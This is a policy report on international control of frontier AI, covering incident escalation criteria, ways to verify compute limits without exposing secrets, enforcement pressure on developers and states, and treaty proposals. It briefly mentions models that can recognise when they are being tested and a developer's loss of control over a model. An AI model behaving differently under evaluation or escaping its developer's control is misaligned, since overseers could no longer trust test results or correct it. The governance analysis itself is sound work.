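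In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) designed a trigger for international action on AI. It applies eight criteria in sequence, including whether AI contributed, how severe the harm was and whether it could cross borders. Three kinds of event go directly to the highest level of escalation, even without confirmed harm: a model helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of model weights, and a developer's loss of control over a model. When they applied the framework to ten incidents, five were escalated, two led to a lower-level alert and three were discarded.

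The framework covered some harms that the existing laws would probably miss. Users of the chatbot Grok created sexualised deepfakes of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour. Under laws that apply to each incident separately, every image could count as a minor case, but under the framework the images were grouped by their common cause and counted as severe harm. Ten cases are a small sample, though, and other assessors might have classified some of them differently.

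Under these criteria, the attack on Hugging Face would count as a loss of control and warrant an immediate international response. The developer's rating in the test case would not meet the criteria, because no incident has occurred. An international body would therefore also need a trigger based on capabilities.

Safety experts also want reports of near misses, because accidents alone are too rare to learn enough from. American nuclear regulators require reports of many events that could lead to large-scale harm, even if they came nowhere near causing it, according to *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025). Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI framework that requires near-miss reporting.

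Companies will report few near misses if each one could lead to a lawsuit. In the United States, pilots can report their mistakes to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. An AI scheme could offer similar protection for near misses, since their lessons can reach the public months later without much harm. It could not do so for an incident like the one at Australia's Medicare portal, where an agent entered a foreign government's system, because the owner of a compromised system needs to know at once.

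### False alarms and the power to declare a crossing

Even a good test produces many false alarms if few models are dangerous. Suppose, again for illustration, that 10 of 200 models are dangerous, and that a test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. It raises 28 alarms, of which 9 are genuine and 19 are false. If testers then apply a second, independent test of the same quality to the flagged models, about 8 genuine alarms and 2 false ones remain. But testers now miss about two dangerous models instead of one. The second test also helps much less if both tests share a flaw, such as models being able to recognise that they are being tested.

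A missed danger may be impossible to reverse, especially if the developer has published the weights. A false alarm loses the developer customers and revenue, and repeated false alarms would lead governments to ignore the system. It therefore makes sense to allow a short pause after one alarm but to require confirmation for a longer pause.

The power to raise that first alarm could go to developers, scientists, governments or an international body's own staff. Developers usually know first when a model crosses a threshold, so they could be required to report it. But a company that expects a costly pause has a reason to conclude that its model falls just short of the threshold. Transformer argues that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier developer should decide whether its own model is safe to release.

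Scientists are more credible, but the UN's panel is not allowed to prescribe policy and has no right to test models. If its findings automatically restricted companies, governments would fight much harder over who sat on it.

Governments have the most legitimacy but may be slow to acknowledge how serious their own incidents are. Japan first rated the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident at level 4, then raised it to 5 a week after the earthquake and to 7 only after a month. Some of the delay reflected real uncertainty, but the French nuclear safety authority had publicly rated the accident at level 6 within days.

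An international body's staff are probably best placed to raise the first alarm, provided they apply published criteria and the resulting pause is short. WHO's Director-General already declares emergencies this way, although the advice that follows is not binding. Scientists could choose and update the tests, and governments could vote on any longer restriction. Governments would also have to set the threshold, because it depends on how much risk they are willing to accept.

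## Checking compliance without exposing secrets

If an international body ordered the developer in the test case to pause training, country C would want proof of the pause before it restrained its own company. That proof is inside data centres that also hold the developer's most valuable secrets. Inspectors would have to learn enough to confirm compliance, but not enough to copy the developer's model.

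### What different rules require inspectors to prove

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND and its partners, divide the task into four checks:

1. The developer really did what it declared.
2. What it declared is allowed.
3. Its known data centres did no other large-scale AI work.
4. It has no hidden data centres.

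A violator will choose the check it is most likely to get past, so the system is only about as strong as its weakest check. If the first three checks each catch 90% of violations and the fourth catches 30%, a careful violator has a 30% chance of being caught.

| Rule | What inspectors must establish | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | The developer ran the required tests on the model it released | Lowest, because the developer wants to supply the proof |
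| No training above a compute limit | No run at any site went over the limit | Moderate at known sites, high if there may be hidden ones |
| Secure storage of weights | The protections work and nobody has taken a copy | Moderate for the protections, but nobody can prove that no copy exists |
| No prohibited use | No user did anything forbidden with the model | Highest, because one misuse may need few chips and the records are private |

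A developer can show inspectors a test result, but it can't show them that it hasn't secretly trained a model. Bans on use are also hard to check because smaller uses of a frontier model may be dangerous too. Baker and colleagues accept this, but they consider only work that takes thousands of chips several months. A ban on certain kinds of research would be even harder to check, since a few people may be able to do the work with little computing power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible mechanisms for checking such a ban.

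Most of the literature therefore focuses on chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) examine how to locate chips, confirm that known chips are not being used for a large training run, and confirm that test results are authentic.

| Method | What it can prove | How it can fail | Intrusiveness | Readiness |
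|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales records and a chip registry | Who acquired which chips | False papers, unrecorded resales | Low | Records exist, a full registry does not |
| Location checks by signal delay | Roughly where a working chip is | No answer from chips in storage or transit | Low | Prototype |
| Satellite images | That a large data centre exists | Small sites look like other buildings | None on site | In use |
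| Power data | How hard a site is working | Other heavy computing can look similar | Low to moderate | Ready for rough estimates |
| Data-centre inspection | How many chips are present and running | Covers only sites inspectors know about | High | In use for export controls |
| Records of training runs | That a declared run happened as described | Says little about undeclared runs | High, unless the data stay protected | Needs research |
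| Hardware attestation | Which code and data a chip used | Security flaws in the chip | Low if the data stay encrypted | Parts exist, but not to treaty standard |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Violations that staff know about | Few people know, or they keep quiet | Moderate | Ready, but of uncertain effect |

### Finding the chips

A registry would track each advanced chip from manufacture to destruction. This is feasible for new chips because very few companies can make them, but existing chips are harder to trace. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but it identified the facilities for only 15% of the total. Further work could trace many of the rest, though perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for.

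Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate sales records alone low in effectiveness and recommend combining several checks, each of which governments could introduce within about a year. One is to measure how quickly a chip answers a signal from a server at a known location. The chip signs its answer with a built-in cryptographic key, and no signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 5 milliseconds must be less than 750 km away. The software would cost under $1 million to develop, and the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, is developing a version. Another check is to pick a serial number at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to hand over that chip at a nearby embassy.

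Satellites can help find undeclared data centres, mainly by their cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* finds that satellites reliably detect sites that use more than 10 megawatts (MW), enough for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, though this threshold comes from a single study. Smaller sites are harder to identify because a 1 MW site has cooling units like those on a hotel or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

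### A training run in chips and megawatts

Suppose a treaty banned training runs above 10^26 FLOP. If each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second, about 40% of an H100's peak, then:

- one chip does about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP a day (4 × 10^14 × 86,400 seconds);
- the run takes about 2.9 million chip-days (10^26 ÷ 3.5 × 10^19);
- finishing in 90 days takes about 32,000 chips.

At roughly one kilowatt per chip, the site would draw about 32 MW and use 69 million kilowatt-hours over the 90 days. That power draw is three times what satellites can reliably detect, so a run at the limit would be hard to miss if it took place at one site. But a million unaccounted-for chips of this kind could support about 30 such runs at once.

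The method weakens as training becomes more efficient. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, a run that produces an equally capable model will need less than 10 MW in a little over a year. The treaty could lower its limit to keep up, but a 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP needs only 3,200 chips and 3.2 MW, which satellites may not pick up.

Distributed training, which splits a run between several sites, has a similar effect. Four sites with 8,000 chips each would draw 8 MW apiece. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are much smaller than frontier ones, but the technique is improving. A registry works better than satellites here because it counts chips wherever they are.

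A limit on training also leaves out the computation used to run the model afterwards. Running the finished model on the same 32,000 chips at the same speed for another 90 days would use another 10^26 FLOP, none of which would count toward the limit. Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from use, because the model spends much of the time producing answers, as it does for customers, and only part of it learning from those answers.

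### Checking what the chips are doing

A data centre that draws 32 MW might be training a model or serving customers. When thousands of chips train one model, they calculate, exchange results and start again in step, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector for this rhythm. On simulated data, with an operator who wasn't trying to hide anything, it caught at least 96% of training runs and gave false alarms 1% of the time. It needs only a meter that takes two readings a second. The detector may be less accurate at real data centres, but it would be a cheap way to check that the site in country B had stopped training while it went on serving customers.

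Inspectors on site can compare serial numbers with the registry and check that the machines work. They should do both, because American prosecutors allege that chip smugglers used non-working replica servers to deceive inspectors. Inspectors also need to find sites that states haven't declared. Before 1991, the IAEA concentrated on declared nuclear sites and missed Iraq's secret weapons programme. It now draws on a much wider range of information about each country.

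To check the training itself, inspectors need records. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to produce them in his 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* During training, the chips would regularly save a copy of the model's weights and compute its hash, a short string that serves as the file's fingerprint. Inspectors would collect hashes from a sample of chips. Later, the developer would declare its code and data, and the inspectors would rerun randomly chosen segments of the training to check that each saved copy led to approximately the next one.

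Inspectors would have to repeat only a small part of the run. Suppose it has 10,000 segments and the developer has lied about 5% of them. If inspectors rerun 50 at random, their chance of finding at least one false segment is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%. This takes 0.5% of the original computation, or about 160 chips for 90 days. If only one segment in 1,000 is false, the chance falls to 5%, so the method is much better at catching large lies than small ones.

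Rerunning segments shows that the declared run took place, but not that the chips did nothing else. To check that, inspectors have to add up the declared work and compare it with the site's total capacity, using power meters or devices that record network traffic. An error of 5% could hide undeclared work on 1,600 of the 32,000 chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic on the link between a data centre and the outside world, but does not address hidden data centres.

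Hardware attestation could be more precise. The chip itself signs a certificate stating which code and data it used. Some AI chips already have the security features this needs, and Britain's AI Security Institute has used them in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit organisation, to run confidential safety tests. But a certificate is only as reliable as the chip, and Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of this technology in 2024. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million insecure chips would cost about $120 billion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that a chip that counts its own FLOP would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common.

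### Asking the people who work there

Governments could start interviewing staff and protecting whistleblowers much sooner. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees confidentially read parts of what their employer has declared, so that they can recognise a lie. Regular in-person meetings with inspectors would make employees harder to intimidate or isolate. Anonymous reporting and financial rewards would also help.

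The usefulness of interviews and whistleblowers depends on how many people know about a violation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4. If each had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. If only 20 trusted people knew, the chance would be 18%. People in a secretive team also influence one another, so the real figure could be lower. As AI does more of the research, fewer people will know what a company is training. Interviews and whistleblowers are still among the few methods that can reveal a hidden data centre of any size.

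### How inspectors can check a model without seeing it

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets governments protect secrets during inspections through a procedure called managed access. During a challenge inspection, the host government may cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking whether banned substances are present. It may also ask inspectors to choose some of the buildings at random instead of entering all of them. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the inspectors' concern another way.

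Nuclear inspectors have used similar limits. The 1987 INF Treaty banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, and inspectors had to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked much like it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how they measured neutrons to identify the type of missile without exposing the warhead's design.

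In a data centre, managed access could mean that escorted inspectors count racks, read serial numbers and check meters while the screens are off. That would be enough to confirm a shutdown, but not to confirm that a model had passed a test or stayed within a training limit, because those checks need the model, its code and its data. Inspection is also riskier than in a chemical plant, since anyone who copies the weights has the whole product.

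Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, propose a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard together. It would work as follows:

1. During training, the developer gives inspectors hashes of its model, code and data. A hash doesn't reveal the file, but the developer can't later substitute a different file without changing the hash.
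2. The developer loads the real files into the neutral data centre, which recomputes the hashes to confirm that they match.
3. The inspectors load their tests, which can stay secret.
4. The computers run the tests, and only a short result leaves the building.

Keeping the result short protects the model, because a thousand pass-or-fail answers contain at most 1,000 bits of information, while a model with a trillion parameters, stored at eight bits each, contains 8 trillion bits. Both sides also have to trust the building, so both would inspect the hardware, and the developer's side would control everything that leaves.

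A zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical proof that convinces someone a statement is true and reveals nothing else, could in principle make the neutral building unnecessary. A developer could use one to prove, without showing anyone the weights, that it had trained a model within the limit. Shavit judged that such proofs take too much computation for large training runs, and proposed a jointly trusted set of computers instead.

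No method hides everything. In the test case, country C would learn roughly how many chips the developer uses and when it trained, and could then estimate the size of its lead. Baker and colleagues consider chip ownership less sensitive than models and code, and they note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. The US government might accept that comparison for the number of chips but not for the result of a cyber test.

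### Is verification good enough yet?

Harack and colleagues conclude that states could verify some AI agreements today, such as a joint research project to which several countries contribute. They think states cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort, even assuming that distributed training works well and algorithms improve quickly. Devices attached to data-centre networks could be ready after perhaps several months of focused work, although their cost and difficulty at scale are unknown. Harack and colleagues expect verification to remain limited for AI in weapons.

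Baker and colleagues are similarly hopeful about the long term. They describe six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could eventually be sufficient alone. Until research advances, however, they expect a determined state to get around the technical layers, so verification would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and national intelligence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least developed. These mechanisms might not be ready before chip manufacturing spreads to more countries, which would make chips harder to track.

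*How to Catch a GPU* is more optimistic about known sites because it allows blunter measures, such as letting permanently stationed inspectors have the power cut if they can't tell what the chips are doing. It therefore treats monitoring of known facilities and newly made chips as technically feasible today, with hidden data centres as the weak point. But it leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty objections, and few governments would let foreign inspectors shut down a data centre that serves their hospitals and banks.

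*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* is more sceptical, because no physical measurement can show in advance whether an AI system will cause harm. This is a strong objection to a rule that bans "dangerous" models, but a much weaker one to a rule about chips, electricity or FLOP, which inspectors can measure without agreeing on what the model might do.

The level of verification needed also depends on how much harm a missed violation could do. A 10% chance of missing a violation may be tolerable if cheating would give a rival a few weeks' advantage, but not if it would give them a decisive military lead. The United States and China would probably demand more certainty from each other than Canada and France would.

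For now, the evidence supports narrow rules at known sites. Governments that agreed on access in advance could confirm within days that the data centre in country B had shut down, or that a developer had run a required test. They could not yet confirm to a rival power's satisfaction that a run had continued only under approved containment. They also could not rule out that the developer had moved the work to an undeclared site.

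## Making companies and states follow a decision

Suppose an international body orders the developer in the test case to pause, and inspectors then report that training has continued. The inspectors have no power to fine the company or cut off its electricity. That power usually belongs to the company's own government, which may not want to use it.

### From a treaty duty to a penalty

An international order normally reaches a company in five stages. A treaty obliges the state to restrain its developers, parliament passes a law, the law gives a regulator its powers, the regulator issues an order or withdraws a licence, and a court or the regulator punishes any breach.

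Legislation is often the slowest stage. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress took another 18 months to pass the law that applied it to companies. International inspectors first visited a commercial American chemical plant in May 2000. The EU had no treaty to implement, but the Commission gained its first enforcement powers over frontier models more than five years after it proposed the AI Act.

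States can avoid delay by passing the laws needed to enforce an international body's decisions before those decisions are made. Under Britain's United Nations Act 1946, ministers can apply Security Council sanctions by order, without a new act of Parliament. If a frontier AI treaty required each state to pass a similar law before joining, a later order to pause could bind companies within days.

Even with a law in place, a government may protect its own company. The American law on chemical weapons lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. In December 2006, Britain's Serious Fraud Office dropped an investigation into Saudi deals by BAE Systems, the country's largest arms maker, after Saudi Arabia threatened to end security cooperation. Britain belonged to an OECD treaty that forbids governments to let relations with another state influence such cases.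 But BAE also did business in the United States, where it pleaded guilty to related charges in 2010 and paid $400 million. A second state with power over a company can sometimes punish it when its home state does not.

Decisions are harder to enforce against secret state projects. The Soviet Union joined the treaty banning biological weapons and then ran a huge weapons programme, partly under the cover of a civilian agency called Biopreparat. In the test case, country A's government could take over the training run and classify it. The country's regulator might then lack the clearance to ask questions, and the government would have little reason to fine its own project. Any pressure would have to come from other states, which might not know about the run.

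### Who holds which kind of pressure

| Pressure | Who holds it | What it does | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market access | Large markets, especially the United States, the EU and China | Bars sales until the company complies | The company earns enough elsewhere or sells nothing |
| Advanced chips | Mainly the United States, Taiwan and South Korea | Stops new supplies | Chips already delivered, smuggled or made at home |
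| Chip-making equipment | The Netherlands, Japan and the United States | Keeps a country from making its own advanced chips | Takes years to work |
| Cloud services | Mostly the United States, home of the three largest providers | Cuts off rented computing power | Some developers have their own data centres |
| Public listing | A body whose judgement banks and investors trust | Makes finance and contracts harder to get | Powerful states may ignore it |
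| Insurance and liability | Insurers, courts and governments that require cover | Makes dangerous models expensive | Rich companies can cover their own losses |
| Sanctions | The Security Council, and states with major banks and currencies | Freezes assets and forbids dealings | Vetoes, and trade through third countries |

Cutting off chips can work quickly. In April 2018, the US Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment that had broken an earlier settlement over illegal exports to Iran. ZTE stopped its main operations within a month. It then paid $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and accepted compliance monitors for ten years. But President Trump had stepped in to save the company after talking to Xi Jinping, so both law and politics affected the penalty.

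An AI developer is less exposed to a supply ban than ZTE was. A phone maker needs new chips every week, but a developer that has already installed 32,000 chips can finish its training run without buying more. A ban would therefore threaten its next model more than its current one.

Europe has some power of its own because the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to print the most advanced chips, including those designed by American companies. But ASML's machines contain American technology, so the US government also has a say in who can buy them.

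Cloud providers and insurers can enforce rules that governments make. In July 2025, Microsoft cut off services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner under EU sanctions, and restored them about a week later after Nayara went to court. In December 2022, the G7 and its partners barred their insurers from covering ships that carried Russian oil sold above a set price. Those insurers covered most of the world's tankers, but Russia assembled a "shadow fleet" of old ships with other insurance or none. An AI developer could also look for another insurer, though it would have trouble finding one large enough to cover a catastrophe.

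### How the Financial Action Task Force gets countries to change their laws

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has used public listing to spread rules against money laundering and terrorist financing across most of the world, even though listing looks like the weakest kind of pressure because it includes no order. The G7 set up the FATF in 1989 without a treaty, and its network now includes more than 200 jurisdictions and observers.

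A team of about five experts reviews each country's laws and visits for roughly ten working days. The FATF's members discuss the report at a plenary meeting at least 27 weeks later. Three times a year, they publish a grey list of places that have promised to fix serious weaknesses by agreed deadlines and a black list of those that have not done enough or are not cooperating. The 27-week wait alone is longer than the rival's four-month delay in the test case, so a similar process could press a country to pass good laws but could not stop a particular training run in time.

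A grey-listing carries no formal penalty. FATF does not ask banks to apply stricter checks to the 22 jurisdictions on its *grey list* (June 2026), and it discourages banks from cutting off whole classes of customers. But many banks have automated systems that rate the risk of each country, and a listing can lead them to tighten limits, add checks or end a relationship with a local bank. Regulators also encourage banks to pay attention to the list. In *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026), for instance, the New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs tells firms to stay up to date with it. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, attributes FATF's influence to this pressure from banks and investors, which gives governments a reason to change their laws.

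Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) tried to measure the effect in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, an Inter-American Development Bank study of 86 countries, 45 of which the FATF grey-listed at some point in the period. They compared financial flows around each listing with expected flows, using machine learning to choose which other economic factors to control for. They also looked for a sudden break in flows when the FATF published its decision. Inflows of bank money and capital fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. For a country with an annual GDP of $100 billion, that is $325 million to $650 million a quarter. Countries recovered only 40% to 70% of the loss after leaving the list.

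Other researchers disagree about the size of the effect, or whether there is one. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, studied 89 mostly emerging and developing countries and put the fall at 7.6% of GDP, roughly three to six times as much. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, doubted that markets enforce the lists. In later work they found no significant link between listing and four measures of financial flows. They pointed out that banks have many competing lists and can buy detailed information about individual clients, so a warning about a whole country may add little. They argued that governments change their laws because they believe listing will hurt them, whether or not it does.

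A fall in inflows also does not show that money laundering has decreased. Lagarda and Verastegui acknowledge that some of the money may have moved to informal dealers or cryptocurrencies, which their data do not cover. A list of countries with weak AI rules could similarly push developers towards less visible data centres.

The lists also hurt weaker countries most. Lagarda and Verastegui found that the loss of inflows was concentrated in emerging and developing economies. *Do Things Fall Apart?* (2024) attributes this burden partly to bias in the listing process. Afronomicslaw (2024) noted that the FATF had never listed Singapore, Hong Kong, Luxembourg or Japan, although all four are among the biggest suppliers of financial secrecy. The June list did include two wealthy countries, Monaco and Kuwait, but most of the others were poor or middle-income.

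An AI list would have the same bias, which matters more for AI. A small country that wants foreign investment in data centres would probably change its laws to stay off the list, which could keep it from becoming a haven for developers avoiding the rules elsewhere. Grey-listing would put much less pressure on the United States and China, because few investors would leave either country over it. The FATF also had American support from the start, which an AI list would probably lack.

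### When obeying pays

President Macron has proposed a more direct penalty. In a video message to the Bridgetown summit in November, he argued that companies and countries should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call to get access to markets. According to dpa-AFX, he said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Call by then.

Trade conditions of this kind have worked before. The Montreal Protocol forbids its members to buy CFCs from countries outside the treaty, which gave those countries a reason to join. But France could not impose Macron's condition alone, because the EU decides trade policy and the rules for AI models across its single market. The Call's principles are also too general to enforce at a border. OpenAI and Anthropic have already signed, so a condition that required only a signature would change nothing for them.

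Suppose the EU or a larger coalition turned those principles into a rule and barred any company that broke it. A purely selfish company would obey if

p × m × R > G

where R is what it earns worldwide in a year from the product, after the cost of serving customers, m is the coalition's share of those earnings, p is the chance that the coalition discovers a breach and acts on it, and G is what the company gains by ignoring the rule.

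Suppose the company's earnings, R, are $20 billion and its gain from disobeying, G, is $3 billion, perhaps from reaching customers before a rival does. If the coalition is certain to catch the company, its members must account for more than 15% of those earnings to make obeying more profitable. If the coalition would act on only 60% of breaches, they must account for more than 25%. The table shows the company's expected loss from disobeying, in billions of dollars, assuming that its earnings follow each country's share of world economic output. The company obeys wherever the figure is above 3.

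| Coalition | Share of earnings | Breach certain to be caught | 60% chance of being caught | Model used only internally, older products barred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First six governments to sign the Paris Call | 7% | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| EU | 18% | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| EU, UK, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia | 30% | 6.0 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Those countries and the United States | 56% | 11.2 | 6.7 | 4.5 |

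The last column is for a developer that keeps its new model in-house, for example to speed up its own research. It sells nothing made with that model, so barring the model from the market costs it nothing, however large the coalition. The coalition would have to bar the company's older products instead. If those earn $8 billion a year, the coalition's markets must account for 37.5% of the company's earnings, even if the coalition is certain to discover the breach. No coalition in the table reaches that share without the United States. Discovery is also less likely when no customer sees the model.

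These figures are probably too favourable to the coalition. An American developer is likely to earn more at home, and less abroad, than the United States' share of world output suggests. The rival in country C may sell almost nothing abroad. If it earned the same $20 billion but made 95% of that at home, all other countries acting together could threaten only $1 billion.

The coalition must also be willing to carry out its threat. If its hospitals and banks depend on the company's models, barring those models hurts the coalition's own citizens, and the company knows this. The threat is more believable if another developer that follows the rule can supply replacements.

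### Retaliation, trade law and substitutes

A host state can retaliate against outside pressure. In June 2025, Canada dropped a tax on large technology companies two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. That August, he threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules, in his view, discriminated against American technology companies. China has similar means. When it began requiring export licences for several rare earth metals and magnets in April 2025, some car factories in Europe and the United States had to halt production. The compliance formula leaves out such losses because the coalition's governments bear them, but they could easily outweigh the benefit of enforcing a rule against one company.

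World Trade Organization rules generally forbid members to treat one member's goods or services worse than another's. A ban on models from countries that reject a safety rule might therefore be illegal unless an exception applies. One exception covers measures that a government considers necessary for its essential security in wartime or another emergency in international relations. In 2019, a WTO panel ruled that judges may examine whether such an emergency exists, so a general fear of future AI might not qualify. Another exception covers actions that governments take under their UN Charter duties to maintain peace and security. It would protect governments carrying out a Security Council order but not a coalition acting on its own.

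The United States could also use these exceptions to defend its retaliation as a security measure, as the coalition did for its ban. The WTO's appeal body has lacked enough judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses can leave the dispute unresolved by appealing. In practice, trade law would do little to stop a ban, whether or not it was justified.

Substitution takes longer than retaliation but is harder to reverse. After the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, China put more money into its own industry, and Huawei developed AI chips to replace Nvidia's. Those chips would weaken the pressure if they were good enough and numerous enough to train a dangerous model, even if they didn't match Nvidia's best. A coalition that expects to need this pressure later therefore has a reason not to use it in minor disputes.

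### A state that can act alone

The US government can apply several of these kinds of pressure at once, and it showed in June 2026 that it can do so without a coalition. To get the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lifted, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks in the models, work with the government on standards and future model releases, and report malicious activity. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes these terms from a letter by Commerce Secretary Lutnick. An international regulator might ask for similar commitments, but Anthropic made these to one government, which had no duty to share what it learned.

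OpenAI accepted a similar restriction on GPT-5.6 but said it didn't believe such a process "should become the long-term default" (Gold 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

America's allies had to ask for access to its advanced models. At the G7 summit in Evian in June, Macron welcomed American recognition that frontier models could be dangerous but called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction, according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI and democracies to cooperate* (2026). The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give selected countries or companies access. It would help the partners defend their networks, but the need to stay on good terms with Washington could make them less willing to enforce a common rule against an American company.

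Using this power alone has a commercial cost. Macron warned that nobody would buy American AI if they feared losing it at any moment, Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports. European governments have since tried to become less dependent. In December, Mistral, the French AI developer, and ASML agreed to expand Europe's computing capacity, and the two plan to create chip development centres with the carmaker BMW. Macron said the projects did not yet have timelines or budgets, according to UNN's *Europe no longer wants to depend on the US and China* (2026). For at least the next few years, a coalition would need American help to cut off a developer's chips, while the United States could do so alone.

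## Proposals for a global treaty or agency

A coalition can pressure a developer only through the markets and supplies its members control, whereas a global treaty would oblige every member, including the developer's home state, to enforce the same rule. Finland and Norway want governments to consider a new international institution, Singapore has suggested a framework convention, and researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted a complete treaty.

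People who call for "an agency" may have three different powers in mind. An agency could set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, inspect laboratories and data centres to check that developers follow them, or forbid a training run or a release. The IAEA sets standards and inspects, but it can't order a state to close a reactor. Governments give up far more control to an agency that can forbid training runs or releases than to one that only sets standards.

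### The Finnish-Norwegian call

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched their appeal on 21 September 2026. The text, President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks.
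2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore creating an institution that can set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The 22 original signatures came from 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. By 20 November, the total had reached 32 states and the Commission. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed at the launch (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Kazakhstan signed although it had helped found China's World AI Cooperation Organization,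 so a country can evidently take part in both.

The call creates no legal duty, though some news reports made it sound stronger than it is. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) described it as urging binding safety measures. Hindustan Times noted that the call also sets no thresholds and establishes no agency or compulsory global testing. The word "mandatory" appears in a request to companies, but the text mentions no law that would make them comply.

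The call also includes no voting rule, no right to enter a laboratory, no penalty and no power to stop anything, which are the parts of an institution that governments would find hardest to accept. An agency could "enable" verification by publishing methods for national inspectors, without sending its own. The signatories did not ask for a slowdown either, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* observed.

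The power to convene states would still be useful in the test case, because the developer's rating is the kind of event that would trigger a meeting. But someone would have to report the rating, and the developer could keep training while governments talked. The call proposes tests before release, but release may be months away.

### Singapore's framework convention

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly on 26 September that governments should explore all options, including a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. He wanted rigorous testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways to intervene when they misbehave. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he named the IAEA and the UN's International Telecommunication Union as possible models for an institution that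 sets technical standards. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, also called for a common legal framework.

Balakrishnan thought superpower rivalry and the money at stake had made it too late for a general halt. But that view is compatible with a power to intervene against one dangerous system, so a later protocol could in principle cover the developer in the test case. Singapore has not published a draft of such a protocol. A convention with only general duties might oblige country A to cooperate with its neighbours, but it would not settle whether the training may continue.

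### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who want to stop frontier development altogether. Its fifteen draft articles are meant to prevent anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until it is safe to do so, which the researchers think could take decades. The draft goes further than *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which had already borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

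The MIRI draft requires monitoring of any training run above 10^22 FLOP and bans any run above 10^24. It also bans further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP. The 10^24 limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold for extra duties and a hundredth of California's. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The agreement would therefore ban new models trained with as much compute as GPT-4, which was released in 2023. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that companies could continue to offer existing models.

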